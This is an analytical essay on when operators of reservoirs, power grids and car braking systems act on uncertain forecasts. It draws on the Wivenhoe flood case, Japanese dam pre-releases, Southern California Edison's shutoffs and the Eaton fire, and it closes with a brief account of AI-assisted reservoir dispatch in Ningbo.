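The trial judge had accepted three of Christensen's ten plans. The earliest, Simulation C, starts on 2 January. It uses one-day forecasts and keeps the gates open, lowering the lake to 63.79 metres by 1 p.m. on 9 January, nearly five metres below its actual level that morning. Another expert, Mustafa Altinakar, ran the simulated releases through a computer model of the river that divided the flooded area into 10-metre squares. The judge concluded that the sports shop and several claimants' homes would have stayed dry. He could not conclude this about a storage site that another claimant used, so some of the flooding may have been unavoidable even under the most ambitious plan.

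Simulation F is a more modest test because it starts on 8 January, when the forecasts were already severe. That day it releases 100,000 megalitres more than flows into Wivenhoe, whereas the lake actually gained 35,000 megalitres. The simulation therefore leaves 135,000 megalitres more room, about 12 percent of the space below the first fuse plug, although 26,000 of that is water held back upstream in Somerset Dam.

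If the engineers had released 3,000 m³/s instead of 1,300 on 8 and 9 January, they would have cleared an extra 294,000 megalitres. With 10,000 m³/s flowing in and 4,000 flowing out, that space would take nearly 14 hours to fill. During the actual flood, inflow stayed above 5,000 m³/s for one stretch of 13 hours. The extra space could have let the engineers delay or reduce the large release while the tributaries were at their highest. This rough calculation ignores the water already in the tributaries on the 8th and 9th, which would have limited the early releases. Releasing 3,000 m³/s would also have submerged the rural bridges for two days.

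A state Commission of Inquiry, separate from the lawsuit, examined the flood in 2011 and 2012. The trial judge did not read its report, and the parties put only parts of its evidence before him, so his conclusions rest on the plaintiff's modelling and the defendants' criticisms of it.

### How blame can push an operator towards waiting

The trial judge found that the engineers would reduce a release because of a forecast but would not increase one, although the forecasts were equally uncertain in both cases.

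The engineers would have faced very different consequences for the two errors. If they had flooded the bridges with early releases and the rain had gone elsewhere, rural residents would have known within hours who had cut them off. The water would also have been wasted in a region that had come through a severe drought from 2001 to 2008. If the engineers had waited and the storm had come, many people would have blamed the storm.

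In the earlier example of a reservoir that refills, $2 million of water and $38 million of avoidable flood damage gave a threshold of 5 percent. If the operator expects full blame for the lost water but blame for only a tenth of the flood damage, because people put the rest down to nature, the threshold that minimises blame rises to 2/(2 + 3.8), or 34 percent. An operator who cares about the public and reads the forecast correctly can therefore still wait far too long.

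It is uncertain whether this happened at Wivenhoe. The Court of Appeal judged what the engineers did, not what they were thinking, and the trial judge distrusted much of the engineers' own evidence. Concern for rural communities, which the manual asked them to consider, could also explain the delay. Waiting did eventually bring considerable blame and a trial with more than 10,000 pages of transcript, but the trial began almost seven years after the flood. An operator deciding tonight may worry much more about tomorrow's complaints than about a trial years away.

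The Court of Appeal observed that Seqwater's only tool was to open or close the gates, so the law drew no distinction between acting and failing to act. Queensland law also protected an owner who followed the manual honestly and without negligence, and passed any remaining liability to the State. Such protection can make the two errors less unequal, but only if the manual is clear about when to release water on a forecast. The trial judge noted that the decision to use forecasts is usually made in a dam's manual, not by the engineers on duty. The Wivenhoe manual instructed engineers to use forecasts, but it was ambiguous enough that experts still disagreed about its meaning seven years later.

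### Judging a decision by what was known

Both courts tried to judge the engineers by the information available in January 2011. This was difficult because the forecasts gave ranges of rainfall without probabilities, so an engineer could not compare the chance of a damaging flood with a threshold. The trial judge found that, at all relevant times, there had been a reasonable possibility of rain on the scale that eventually fell. That finding supports preparing for such rain, but "a reasonable possibility" could mean a 5 percent chance or a 40 percent chance.

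Hindsight can also influence the alternative plan. Christensen knew how the storm had ended when he wrote his simulations. The judge initially suspected that this had influenced Christensen, and changed his mind only after watching lawyers question him for 22 days. As a further safeguard, the Court of Appeal required the plaintiff to show that no reasonably competent engineer in the same circumstances could have acted as these engineers did. Showing that a simulated plan was reasonable wasn't enough, because several reasonable plans may exist.

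The engineers' memories were little help, and one engineer accepted that he could not recall how he had interpreted the manual during the flood. Both courts relied on surviving records, such as situation reports and saved runs of the computer models, to work out what the engineers had considered.

The Court of Appeal held that failing to lower the lake below full supply level in the first days of January was not negligent even by the ordinary standard. But no court has decided whether holding the water from 6 to 9 January was ordinary negligence under the manual as the Court of Appeal read it. The trial judge had made no findings for those days that assumed engineers could count their own releases, and the Court of Appeal applied only the more lenient test. A private company running a dam, or a public one in a place without a law like section 36, therefore could not safely rely on Seqwater's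 victory.

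## What went wrong at other dams?

Two courts examined the decisions at Wivenhoe almost hour by hour. For most other dams, the evidence is an operator's log, a ministry's summary or a newspaper interview with a flooded farmer. These sources seldom establish who was at fault, but they record errors that are absent from the Wivenhoe case, such as releasing water for storms that never came.

### Water released without a forecast

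Operators at Lake Mendocino drained the flood pool just before a drought. They did not use a forecast to make that decision, so the loss was not a forecasting failure.

A rule that always empties the flood pool leads to the same releases as predicting a flood every day of the winter. In a dry year, nearly all of those releases waste water.

Nobody in December 2012 could have known that the next months would be dry, but an operator could have kept the water into spring using only short forecasts. The outlet can clear a modest amount of extra water in about two days, so the operator could have checked the forecast each day and kept the water as long as no big storm was due within five days. The Corps accepted that the rule was at fault, and the FIRO programme began as its response.

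### A storm that fell short

Japanese officials call a false alarm a *karaburi*, a batter's swing that misses the ball. Wakayama Prefecture's *令和３年度 事前放流実績*, a list of pre-releases in fiscal 2021, records one at Hirokawa Dam. On 13 August, when a front was forecast to bring heavy rain, operators released water from 11:12 a.m. to 4:28 p.m. They lowered the lake by 3.5 metres, which freed about 240,000 cubic metres (195 acre-feet) of storage. The inflow never reached 40 m³/s, the flow at which operators begin to hold back a flood.

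It did rain, and the gauge at the dam collected 245 mm in 56 hours, which would be remarkable in most countries. If three-quarters of that rain ran off, 1.3 square kilometres of hillside would have supplied as much water as the operators had released. The dam's catchment produces floods of 40 m³/s, so it must be much larger than that, and the lake probably refilled within days.

On the same afternoon, operators at Shichikawa Dam, in the same prefecture, released water ahead of the same front. They cleared about 670,000 cubic metres of space and needed it that night, when inflow passed their flood threshold at 9:46. The gauge there recorded 289 mm of rain. The front led to a false alarm at one dam and a needed release at the other, although their rain totals differed by less than a fifth.

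Some releases that count as successes look much like Hirokawa's. *令和６年における事前放流の実施状況（総括）*, a summary by Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) of pre-releases in 2024, presents Midorikawa Dam as an example of how the method helps. Before Typhoon No. 10 that August, operators lowered the lake by 7.55 metres, which added 4.82 million cubic metres of space to a flood pool of 24 million. The typhoon brought 399 mm of rain. Inflow peaked at 902 m³/s, of which operators let 760 through, and the river at a bridge downstream rose to 2.42 metres instead of an estimated 2.65.

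The lake took in only 2.09 million cubic metres, so at its highest it was still 3.65 metres below its normal level for the flood season. The flood pool alone could have held eleven times that much water, so the pre-release added nothing to the 23 centimetres. Even without the dam, the river would have stayed below the 3-metre mark at which the authorities urge caution. The operators did not necessarily decide badly, since a typhoon that might have brought far more rain was on its way. But the case shows that a ministry can report a harmless release that was larger than needed as a success, as long as some flood arrives.

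The summary gives no national count of false alarms. For Typhoon No. 10, it reports pre-releases at 136 dams and flood control at 98, some of which may not have made pre-releases. At least 38 of the 136 therefore did no flood control during the typhoon. These 38 can't all be counted as false alarms, because half of the 136 were power, water supply or irrigation dams, most of which have no flood pool to regulate with.

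### How a small forecast error becomes a large release error

Operators in Japan calculate the size of a pre-release from a formula in MLIT's *事前放流ガイドライン* (2020), the national guideline. They start to consider a release about three days ahead, and go ahead if the forecast rain over the catchment reaches a threshold set for that dam, usually the amount that would make the river below overflow. They look at two forecasts from the Japan Meteorological Agency, a global model that reaches 84 hours ahead and a finer one that reaches 39 hours, and use whichever shows more rain. In its simpler form, the volume to clear is:

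room to make = (forecast rain × catchment area × runoff coefficient) − flood pool − space already empty − water released during the flood

The runoff coefficient is the share of the rain that reaches the lake. Suppose a dam has a catchment of 100 square kilometres, a flood pool of 15 million cubic metres and no other empty space, and its operators expect to release 10 million during the flood. The forecast is 400 mm and the coefficient is 0.75, the guideline's default for mountains. The storm should bring in 30 million cubic metres, so the operators clear 5 million before the storm. The table shows what happens if the rain differs from the forecast.

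| Actual rain (mm) | Inflow (million m³) | Room needed | Compared with the 5 million cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 24 | 0 | 5 million more than needed |
| 360 | 27 | 2 million | 3 million more than needed |
| 400 | 30 | 5 million | Exact |
| 440 | 33 | 8 million | 3 million too little |

If the inflow forecast is off by 10%, the release will be off by more than 50%. The space the operator needs to free is a small difference between large numbers, so the full error in the inflow carries over to a much smaller quantity. A more careful operator can't do much about this, because the formula magnifies the error.

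In this example, however, forecasting too much rain does less harm than forecasting too little. If 320 mm falls, the operators needn't have released anything, but the storm still more than refills the lake. The lake fails to refill only if less than about 200 mm falls, half the forecast. If 440 mm falls, the flood pool overflows. This helps explain why releasing too much rarely left a lasting shortage in the earlier Japanese simulation. It is also a reasonable argument for using the larger of the two forecasts, although that will produce more false alarms. The example applies less well to Midorikawa, where operators hold back water only when inflow passes 500 m³/s, so most of the water from a long, moderate storm runs straight through.

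The coefficient also adds error. According to the guideline, the standard values assume a nearly saturated catchment and so tend to overstate runoff, though they leave out water that seeps into the lake later. Two American researchers, Eric Shearer and Christine Albano, compared atmospheric rivers of equal strength over 40 years to see what share of the rain reached 42 western reservoirs, Eos reported. The share was about the same each time in some basins but varied widely in others, such as many in the Sierra Nevada, so an operator there could have a perfect rain forecast and still misjudge the inflow.

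The guideline tells operators to recalculate as the forecasts update, which happens every six hours for the global forecast and every three for the finer one. If the forecast falls below the threshold, they must stop releasing water. In one of the guideline's illustrations, the space needed in the reservoir grows from 4 million cubic metres to 5.5 million over three days, and the operators have to reopen the gates after finishing the release. Operators use a single rainfall figure with no probability attached, although the ministry says it expects to use ensemble forecasts later.

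### Who pays for the lost water

An earlier section raised the objection that pre-release protects people on the flood plain at the expense of water users, who get nothing in return. Japan's answer is to compensate them. MLIT's *三重四水系 ダム管理連絡調整協議会（第３回） 議事次第* (2021), the papers for a meeting of dam managers in Mie Prefecture, include the revised guideline of July 2021, which sets out the terms. Three things have to be true:

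1. The water released beforehand did not come back.
2. The loss seriously reduced what the reservoir normally provides.
3. The rain differed markedly from the Meteorological Agency's forecast, and there is a reasonable explanation for the difference.

The payment covers the extra cost of coping:

| Water user | What the payment covers |
|---|---|
| Power companies | Replacement power from thermal plants, minus any extra power generated by the release |
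| Drinking water suppliers | Public notices and tanker trucks, if restrictions start, last longer or tighten |
| Industrial water suppliers | Public notices and alternative sources, under the same conditions |
| Irrigation districts | Sharing water out by turns, and alternative sources |

The list does not include lost harvests or factory output, so a farmer whose rice dies may still be worse off. People should normally file claims within six months of the dam manager's notice that the lake has not recovered. Under the 2021 revision, river authorities should also respond if a pre-release damages the river environment and leaves someone else with an unusual burden.

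Who pays depends on the river and the dam. According to the Japan River Association's one-page table *利水ダム等における事前放流の更なる推進*, the central government pays in full for dams it runs and for private water-use dams on the major rivers. Prefectures pay for their own dams and for dams on smaller rivers, and the central government covers 80 percent of that cost through a special grant. Under the guideline, prefectures need only "consider" compensation, which is a weaker duty than the central government's.

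The threshold formula from earlier, W/(W + D), shows why a country that wants power companies to release water would need something like this. In a false alarm, a power company loses W, the value of the water. The flood damage D falls on other people, so in its own accounts D is zero, the threshold is 100 percent, and it would never release water. Compensation brings W close to zero too, and an agreement with the river authority can then settle whether to release. The national grant may make prefectures too willing to release water. A prefecture that bears a fifth of a $2 million water loss and counts all of $38 million in flood damage has a threshold of about 1 percent, while the right threshold for the country as a whole would be 5 percent.

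Japan used to rely on a different safeguard. NILIM's *事前放流操作*, a technical manual from a research institute under the ministry, describes a draft guideline that limited pre-releases to water that operators could be sure of getting back. Operators used a table of rain already fallen against forecast rain to find how far they could lower the lake. The trial judge in the Wivenhoe case proposed a similar limit. Such a limit protects water users without any payments, but it keeps releases small when the forecast is alarming and uncertain. By paying for mistakes, the ministry could let operators release more.

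Nohara, Kitani and colleagues (2022), in *Decision support for preliminary release of reservoir for flood control*, try to guard against both flooding and failing to refill the reservoir by using different parts of a 51-member ensemble forecast. They estimate the flood from the third-wettest member and the returning water from the average of the five driest. Operators then prepare for a bad storm but release only as much water as a weak one would replace. The forecast's 15-day range matters because hydropower dams often have small outlets and need a long time to lower the lake.

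### Reservoirs that ran out of room

When a flood pool is about to fill, Japanese operators switch to an emergency release, letting out as much water as comes in. MLIT's *ダムの洪水調節に関する検討とりまとめ* (2020), an official panel's report, lists eight such releases among the 213 dams that held back floodwater in July 2018 and six among 146 during the typhoon of October 2019, about 4 percent each time. Nohara and colleagues write that flooding caused severe damage below some of these dams.

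People tend to blame the dam after an emergency release, and whether that is fair depends on the comparison. An operator who passes the inflow through adds nothing to the flood, and the river below carries roughly what it would have carried with no dam. But people downstream have seen a much smaller river for hours, and it then rises quickly. A better comparison is with a dam whose operators had made more room beforehand. Whether they can do so depends on the forecast and the rules. The ministry set up a first panel after the 2018 floods. MLIT's *ダムの洪水調節に関する検討会 とりまとめ 参考資料* (2020) summarises its advice, which included using water supply storage to catch floods and making sure that people downstream understand dam operators' warnings. The national guideline on pre-release followed in April 2020.

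Pre-release has not ended emergency releases. In August 2024, ahead of Typhoon No. 5, operators at Taki Dam in Iwate Prefecture made sure that their flood pool of 6 million cubic metres was empty and then cleared another 900,000 below it. The storm dropped 393 mm, more than the dam's designers had planned for. MLIT gives this sequence:

- 10 August, 1:40 a.m.: the pre-release begins. It ends 24 hours later.
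- 12 August, 6:40 a.m.: inflow peaks at 375 m³/s.
- 10:23 a.m.: the emergency release begins.
- 11:50 a.m.: outflow peaks at 295 m³/s.
- 2:10 p.m.: the emergency release ends.

The ministry estimates that without the pre-release, the outflow would have peaked at 349 m³/s and the emergency would have begun about an hour earlier. It says the pre-release and the flood pool together lowered the river by about 30 centimetres at one bridge and kept it within its banks. The one-hour estimate fits a simple calculation: when inflow exceeds outflow by 250 m³/s, 900,000 cubic metres fills in an hour. A slightly larger pre-release would therefore probably not have avoided the emergency, which lasted nearly four hours.

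The operators had stopped releasing water 29 hours before the inflow peaked. The ministry's account doesn't include the forecasts the operators used, so readers can't tell whether the operators had cleared all the room the forecast called for, had reached the lowest level allowed, or could have kept releasing water.

Space that is already empty in a reservoir doesn't depend on a forecast. On 1 July 2021, operators at Shichikawa Dam began a pre-release at noon, but the inflow reached the flood threshold at 2:12 p.m., before they could lower the lake noticeably. By the morning of 3 July, 446 mm of rain had fallen. But the lake was already low when the pre-release began and had about 3 million cubic metres free, more than four times what they cleared that August. Nationally, lakes that happened to be low already, or that operators had lowered earlier, provided 1.95 billion cubic metres of space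 during the 2024 storms, compared with 570 million from pre-releases.

One power company deliberately keeps empty space in its reservoirs. J-POWER runs several hydroelectric dams on the Kumano River system, south of Osaka, and two groups of dams control about 70 percent of the basin. Since 1997 it had held two of its reservoirs below a voluntary target level. A typhoon devastated the valley in 2011. J-POWER's *ダム運用および情報伝達の改善について* (2018) says that the company took the damage seriously and, as a matter of social responsibility, lowered its targets further from June 2012, with advice from academics and the river authority. The paper doesn't say that the dams had made the flood worse. A lower standing level leaves room for floodwater even when the forecast misses the storm, but the company gives up some stored water every day of the season, including days without a storm.

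### Flooded fields below Shellmouth Dam

In spring 2026, the Manitoba government drew complaints about Shellmouth Dam, on the Assiniboine River in western Canada. For *Dam operations blasted from both sides*, McDowell (2026) interviewed Stan Cochrane, who farms near the river. About 500 acres of his land were under water for a long period, which the article attributes to water released from the reservoir. On 5 June the fields were still too wet for him to finish seeding.

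Cochrane objected to the guideline that keeps the lake at 1,386 feet above sea level before the spring thaw. He wanted the province to draw it down further so that the dam could hold more of the melting snow. That would have been a larger pre-release, made months ahead. If the snowpack then turned out to be thin, the lake might stay low into the summer, which would hurt the people who use it. A campground owner had already criticised the province's management that spring.

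A flood-control dam lowers the peak of a flood by releasing the same water over more days, which can spare a town but keep a low field wet through the planting season. The dam may therefore have harmed Cochrane, as he says, and also protected people downstream, as the province says. No inquiry had examined either claim when the complaints appeared, and the explanation for the flooding comes from a newspaper's account, so it is unclear how much the dam was to blame.

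More rain soon followed. On 24 June the city of Brandon, downstream, was under a flood warning because of high water at the dam and along the river (Brandon Sun, *Brandon still under flood warning*, 2026). Five days later provincial forecasters expected another 60 to 100 mm of rain and said the reservoir could rise by one to three feet (Brandon Sun, *Province issues overland flood warning*, 2026). If operators had held water back in the spring to spare the fields, they would probably have had less room for the June storms. The same operator can therefore face reasonable criticism from farmers who consider only the spring and from city residents who consider only June.

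### The cases side by side

| Case | Type of error | What guided the operators | Result | Who has judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mendocino, 2012 | Water lost with no forecast used | A fixed rule | Shortage the next year | The Corps, which set out to change the rule |
| Hirokawa, 2021 | False alarm | A forecast of heavy rain | 240,000 m³ released, no flood | The prefecture, which lists it as a false alarm |
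| Midorikawa, 2024 | Released more than the flood needed | A typhoon forecast | Less than half the cleared room filled during the flood | The ministry, which counts it as a success |
| Japan, 2018 and 2019 | Too little room | Dam rules, before the national guideline | 14 emergency releases | Official panels, which called for more room |
| Taki, 2024 | Too little room, despite a pre-release | A typhoon forecast | Emergency release, about an hour later than without it | The ministry, which counts it as a success |
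| Shellmouth, 2026 | Release blamed for flooding | A fixed level before the thaw | About 500 acres of one farm under water | Nobody yet |

None of these accounts gives the probability of the storm that the operators were preparing for. Without it, we can't rule out that the decision at Hirokawa was a good one that happened to bring no benefit, or that the decision at Midorikawa was careless but nobody had reason to question it. The officials and reporters judged the cases by their outcomes.

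In several cases, the people in charge also corrected for the error they had just made. The Corps looked for ways to keep more water after losing some, while J-POWER and the Japanese ministry looked for ways to keep more room in reservoirs after floods. Each change may have been right, but one bad year is little evidence of how often the opposite error will occur. Delaney and colleagues found the same weakness when they tuned a risk tolerance curve on years without a great flood, and the curve performed very well until such a flood occurred.

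## Does the same problem arise outside reservoirs?

Like dam operators, power companies and carmakers have to decide whether to act on uncertain forecasts. A utility can cut the power before a windstorm so its lines can't start a fire, and a car can brake for a collision that its sensors predict. The utility has days to prepare and the car has seconds, so comparing them helps show which of the dam operators' methods depend on having time.

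### When a utility cuts the power

In a dry windstorm, a branch blown against a live wire can start a fire that spreads before crews can reach it. Southern California Edison has shut off lines to prevent such fires since 2018. Its *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 26, 2026 De-Energization Event* (2026) describes the current rules. Normally, the Fire Potential Index, a score from 1 to 17 that combines wind, dry air and the moisture in vegetation, must reach a threshold, which is 13 in most areas, before operators cut power to a line. The wind must also be close to a limit for that type of line, and rising.

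| Type of line | Usual limit, sustained wind (mph) | Usual limit, gusts (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood lines, bare wire | 31 | 46 |
| Neighbourhood lines, fully covered wire | 40 | 58 |
| Sub-transmission lines | 56 | 68 |
| Transmission lines | 68 | 82 |

Edison lowers these limits when equipment is worn or few firefighters are available. For transmission lines, the limits can be as low as 51 mph for sustained winds and 62 mph for gusts.

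The wind figures are mostly measurements, not forecasts. Unlike a dam operator with a slow outlet, a utility can open a switch remotely, so it loses little by waiting until the wind arrives.

Customers do need notice, though, so Edison warns them based on a forecast. According to Southern California Edison's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff Action Plan* (2026), it sends a warning whenever a customer has at least a 25 percent chance of reaching the shutoff criteria. Edison acknowledges that a higher threshold would mean fewer false warnings but more missed ones. It therefore warns customers early, on a weak forecast, and leaves the more disruptive step of shutting off power until later.

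Edison makes an exception for lines whose failure could set a city on fire, and may shut them off based on a forecast, before the wind arrives. In January 2025 it also shut off some circuits below their thresholds after losing contact with the system that monitors and controls the grid. An operator who may soon be unable to act has a reason to act sooner, as does the operator of a dam whose outlet will have to close when the river rises.

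### What a shutoff costs when nothing burns

The harm can be large. In the week of 7 October 2019, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern California, cut off power to more than 700,000 customers, affecting an estimated 2 million people, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC President Directs PG&E to Take Immediate Corrective Actions* (2019). The commission's president blamed "failures in execution" as well as the size of the shutoff. CBS News reported that during that autumn's shutoffs PG&E gave no advance notice to about 50,000 customers, and none to 1,100 who had registered a medical need for power.

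PG&E's penalty was $106 million (California Public Utilities Commission, *CPUC Holds PG&E Accountable for Flawed Implementation of Fall 2019 PSPS Events*, 2021), but customers had already received $86 million of that as bill credits. Edison now assumes that a shutoff costs each customer $250. At that rate, the October shutoff alone would have cost PG&E's customers at least $175 million. Eight days after the PG&E decision, the Commission (2021) found that all three of the state's big private utilities had broken its guidelines in many of their 2019 shutoffs.

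Two later events at Edison show how often warnings are not followed by the event they predict. The January figures are from Southern California Edison's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post-Event Report* (2025).

| | January 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers warned | 712,769 | 5,631 |
| Warned but not cut off | 382,720 | 5,566 |
| Customers cut off | 363,196 | 65 |
| Circuits cut off | 373 | 1 |
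| Damage or hazards found afterwards | 72 | 0 |

In July, about 1 percent of the warned customers lost power, far below Edison's 25 percent threshold for sending a warning. In January, 46 percent did. Two storms can't show whether the forecasts are biased, because customers in the same storm tend to lose power together or not at all. The January figures also imply that about 33,000 customers lost power with no advance warning. This happened partly because Edison waited for the wind, which sometimes rose faster than forecasters expected.

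Inspection crews check each line before they restore power, which gives Edison a kind of evidence that dam operators lack. In January, during Edison's largest shutoff up to then, they found 72 cases of damage that might have caused a fire on a live line. At least 301 of the 373 circuits had no visible damage, though some of those lines may still have been dangerous, since a branch can touch a wire and blow away.

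### Was the fire risk high enough?

Edison compares the two harms by dividing a wildfire score by a shutoff score for each circuit. The wildfire score comes from a simulated fire. The shutoff score assumes a 24-hour outage and includes illness and death at rates estimated from past blackouts. Edison reports that the ratio was above 1 wherever it cut the power, and concludes that the benefits of the shutoffs outweighed the risks.

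Edison's 2025 report gives full figures for five circuits. Applying the same weights to the buildings and acres in the simulated fire and the customers on the circuit reproduces all five wildfire scores almost exactly. The score therefore seems to measure the damage if a fire starts, without accounting for how likely the line is to start one.

If so, a ratio above 1 is too weak a test. Customers bear the cost of a shutoff whether or not the line would have started a fire, so the cost-loss rule applies without the adjustment for a reservoir that refills. Edison's ratio is L/C, so the shutoff is worthwhile when the chance of a fire exceeds C/L, which is 1 divided by the ratio.

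| Circuit | Edison's ratio | Chance of a fire needed to justify the shutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Acres | 40 | 2.5% |
| Allview | 48 | 2.1% |
| Acrobat | 65 | 1.5% |
| Acadian | 113 | 0.9% |
| Aidan | 378 | 0.3% |

The 72 damage reports average about one for every five circuits. If one in ten of them would have started a fire of the simulated size, the chance per circuit was about 2 percent, which justifies cutting power to three of these five circuits but not quite the other two. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the answer depends on it. A longer outage also needs a higher chance of fire to justify it. Edison's 2024 shutoffs lasted about a day and a half on average, according to PBS SoCal's *SoCal Edison Warns Customers to Prepare for More Power Shut-Offs This Year* (2025).

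Operators use wind and dryness limits as well as the ratio, and these limits partly substitute for the missing probability. But the limits don't show what chance of a fire Edison is willing to accept.

Keeping the lines live doesn't guarantee power either. Los Angeles's city utility doesn't shut off power preventively, yet about 155,000 of its customers, roughly a tenth, had no power on 8 January 2025, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

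### The Eaton fire

On the evening of 7 January 2025, during the same windstorm, a fire started below Edison's transmission towers in Eaton Canyon, north-east of Los Angeles. It killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses. After 18 months, investigators blamed electrical arcing on an out-of-service Edison tower (Los Angeles County Fire Department, *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases the Investigative Reports*, 2026). The arcing threw hot metal into dry vegetation, which caught fire 12 seconds later (LAist, *Edison equipment caused deadly Eaton Fire, LA County Fire investigators conclude*, 2026).

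Edison had not shut off the live transmission lines in the canyon. Its chief executive said winds usually had to reach 60 to 80 mph before the company would consider cutting power to such lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Altadena winds weren't strong enough to warrant Edison shutting off transmission lines* (2025). A gauge at the end of the canyon recorded gusts of 63 mph at 2:20 p.m., 59 mph at about 6 p.m., minutes before the first report of the fire, and 70 mph at 9:30 p.m. Nobody knows how hard the wind was blowing at the tower, which stands higher up in the hills. Edison has since said it will check whether its weather stations are close enough to the lines they represent.

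A better wind reading might not have been enough, because the line on the suspect tower had carried no power for more than 50 years. *Eaton Fire Investigation Concludes* (South Pasadenan, 2026) describes one leading theory, induction, in which the magnetic field around live lines creates a current in an idle line nearby. Southern California Edison (2025) told the regulator that a fault on a distant line had briefly raised the current on the canyon's four live lines, within their design limits. The chief executive of Edison's parent company has said that the exact mechanism may never be known (Stone, 2026, *Edison CEO says we may never know exactly how Eaton Fire sparked*).

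If induction was the cause, operators could have prevented the fire only by cutting power to the neighbouring lines. A rule that judges each live line by the wind it can withstand doesn't cover that danger. Cutting power to the four lines might also have caused little disruption. When Edison did so on 12 January, no customer lost power, although the fires and shutoffs had changed the demands on the grid by then. When an action does almost no harm, the cost-loss threshold is close to zero, so even a remote danger can justify it.

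Lines serving homes also failed that day. NPR (2025) found that Southern California Edison had left the power on in most circuits in Altadena, the town below the canyon. Firefighters went out at least 35 times for fallen or arcing wires, 30 of them before 6 p.m. NPR (2025) linked at least one fire in the town to such a line, hours before the canyon fire. Edison said it had cut power to the lines just west of the canyon well before the canyon fire began.

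Investigators have determined the cause, but not who was at fault. The district attorney is still reviewing the evidence, and a civil trial is due to begin on 25 January 2027. If regulators find that Edison acted as a reasonable operator, a state fund of about $21 billion may reimburse it.

Public pressure has pushed Edison both to shut off power more and to shut it off less. It had 8 shutoff events in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, and it lowered its fire index threshold in 2025. That October, the regulator's president wrote to complain about the scope and length of its shutoffs. Edison was also facing lawsuits at the time for leaving lines on.

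### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors predict a collision. The best evidence on how many crashes it prevents is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The study matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

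People may drive cars with the system different distances than cars without it, so the study compared crashes that the system should prevent with control crashes that it shouldn't affect. If cars without the system have 100 relevant crashes for every 100 control crashes, and cars with it have 51, the system has prevented about 49 percent of the relevant crashes.

| Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|
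| Striking the vehicle ahead, all crashes | 49.1% |
| Striking the vehicle ahead, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% |
| Striking a pedestrian or cyclist, any injury | 8.5% |

Newer versions reduced all crashes with the vehicle ahead by 53 percent, up from 44 percent. The researchers knew which cars had the system but not whether drivers had switched it off, so the benefit when the system is on may be larger.

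The figures for hitting the vehicle ahead leave out most of the harm from false braking. A car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be struck from behind than to strike anything. NHTSA's investigations give some idea of the problem:

- In Daimler trucks, NHTSA counted 347 reported incidents of possible false emergency braking, 24 of which involved a crash or fire.
- Honda acknowledged 412 reports in an investigation that may affect more than 290,000 cars, according to Accardi, in *Key Honda Safety System Under Investigation For Causing Crashes*.
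- Hyundai recalled 421,000 cars in the United States, as NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* reported.

These counts can't be compared with the number of crashes prevented, because they don't show how often the systems braked correctly, and many drivers never report a false activation.

Tesla's "phantom braking" is a different fault, which affected its cruise control and driver-assistance software, but it is useful evidence of what false braking does. NHTSA closed its case in *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) after about 25,900 incidents, in which it identified no collisions. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers overrode the braking with the accelerator. Complaints fell after Tesla updated the software in early 2022, although NHTSA did not rule out a defect.

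### The three systems compared

| | Reservoir pre-release | Power shutoff | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo it? | Only when rain refills the lake | Yes, after crews inspect the line, but not the harm done meanwhile | Yes, within seconds, unless another vehicle has already hit the car |
| Lead time | Days | Days to warn, often minutes to act | Seconds |
| How often can people check decisions? | A few large storms in decades | Several storms a year, with inspections afterwards | Crash records from millions of cars |
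| Is partial action possible? | Yes, any volume up to the outlet's limit | Yes, by cutting only some sections | Yes, by warning first or braking gently |
| Who bears a false alarm? | Water users | Customers, especially those who need power for medical reasons | People in the car and the vehicle behind |
| Who bears a miss? | People on the flood plain | People in the fire's path | People in the car, the vehicle ahead, and pedestrians |

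Restoring power takes longer than cutting it. Restoring the five January circuits took two to seven hours after Edison declared the danger over, and one circuit was off for nearly eight days.

### Which lessons carry over

Staged action works in all three systems, but the useful first stage differs. At a reservoir, it is releasing the water that the outlet couldn't release in time if the operator waited. For a utility, it is a warning, because customers need time to prepare but the shutoff itself is quick. For a car, it can be an alarm, followed by braking.

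Stated thresholds also apply outside reservoirs, and they matter more when there is less time to act. A dam operator can question a threshold during a storm, but a car's designers have to choose one long before the car meets an obstacle. Any threshold covers only the dangers its authors had in mind, and in the case of the Eaton fire, those apparently did not include an idle power line.

Waiting for better information helps a utility more than a dam operator, because the utility can act quickly once the wind rises. In a car, waiting has no benefit. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 mph towards a stationary obstacle 51 metres away, which is about the distance it needs to stop if it slows by 7 metres per second every second. If it first asks the driver, who takes 1.5 seconds to answer, it covers 40 metres before braking and hits the obstacle at about 53 mph.

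Instead of requiring permission before a system acts, designers can give people an easy way to cancel the action once it has started. The Tesla drivers could cancel, and the braking was mild enough for them to do so. This works only when the action can be reversed quickly, so it would do little for a dam operator whose released water has already gone downstream.

Carmakers can also learn from mistakes across millions of vehicles and correct the software, whereas the operators of one reservoir have only a few large storms to learn from.

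## What does AI already do at reservoirs?

At large dams, people still decide when to open the gates, even where AI does most of the calculation. A program could forecast how much water is coming, recommend a release, or move the gate itself. By late 2026, Chinese agencies were using AI for flood forecasts across the country, and dispatchers in some places were also getting recommended releases from it. The programs that release water on a forecast without a person deciding mostly run small stormwater ponds and follow fairly simple rules.

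### Ningbo's dispatchers

Ningbo, a city on China's east coast, is short of water and often in the path of typhoons. Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026) describes the software that Ningbo's dispatchers used in August 2026 for the city's 16 main flood-control reservoirs. Every five minutes the software takes in the latest rain forecasts and water levels and recalculates how much water to release, how much the reservoirs can store later, and how much room they will have when the flood peaks. The AI model runs a complete flood scenario for the local river basin in five to ten seconds, down from five to ten minutes. Dispatchers then adjust the releases themselves.

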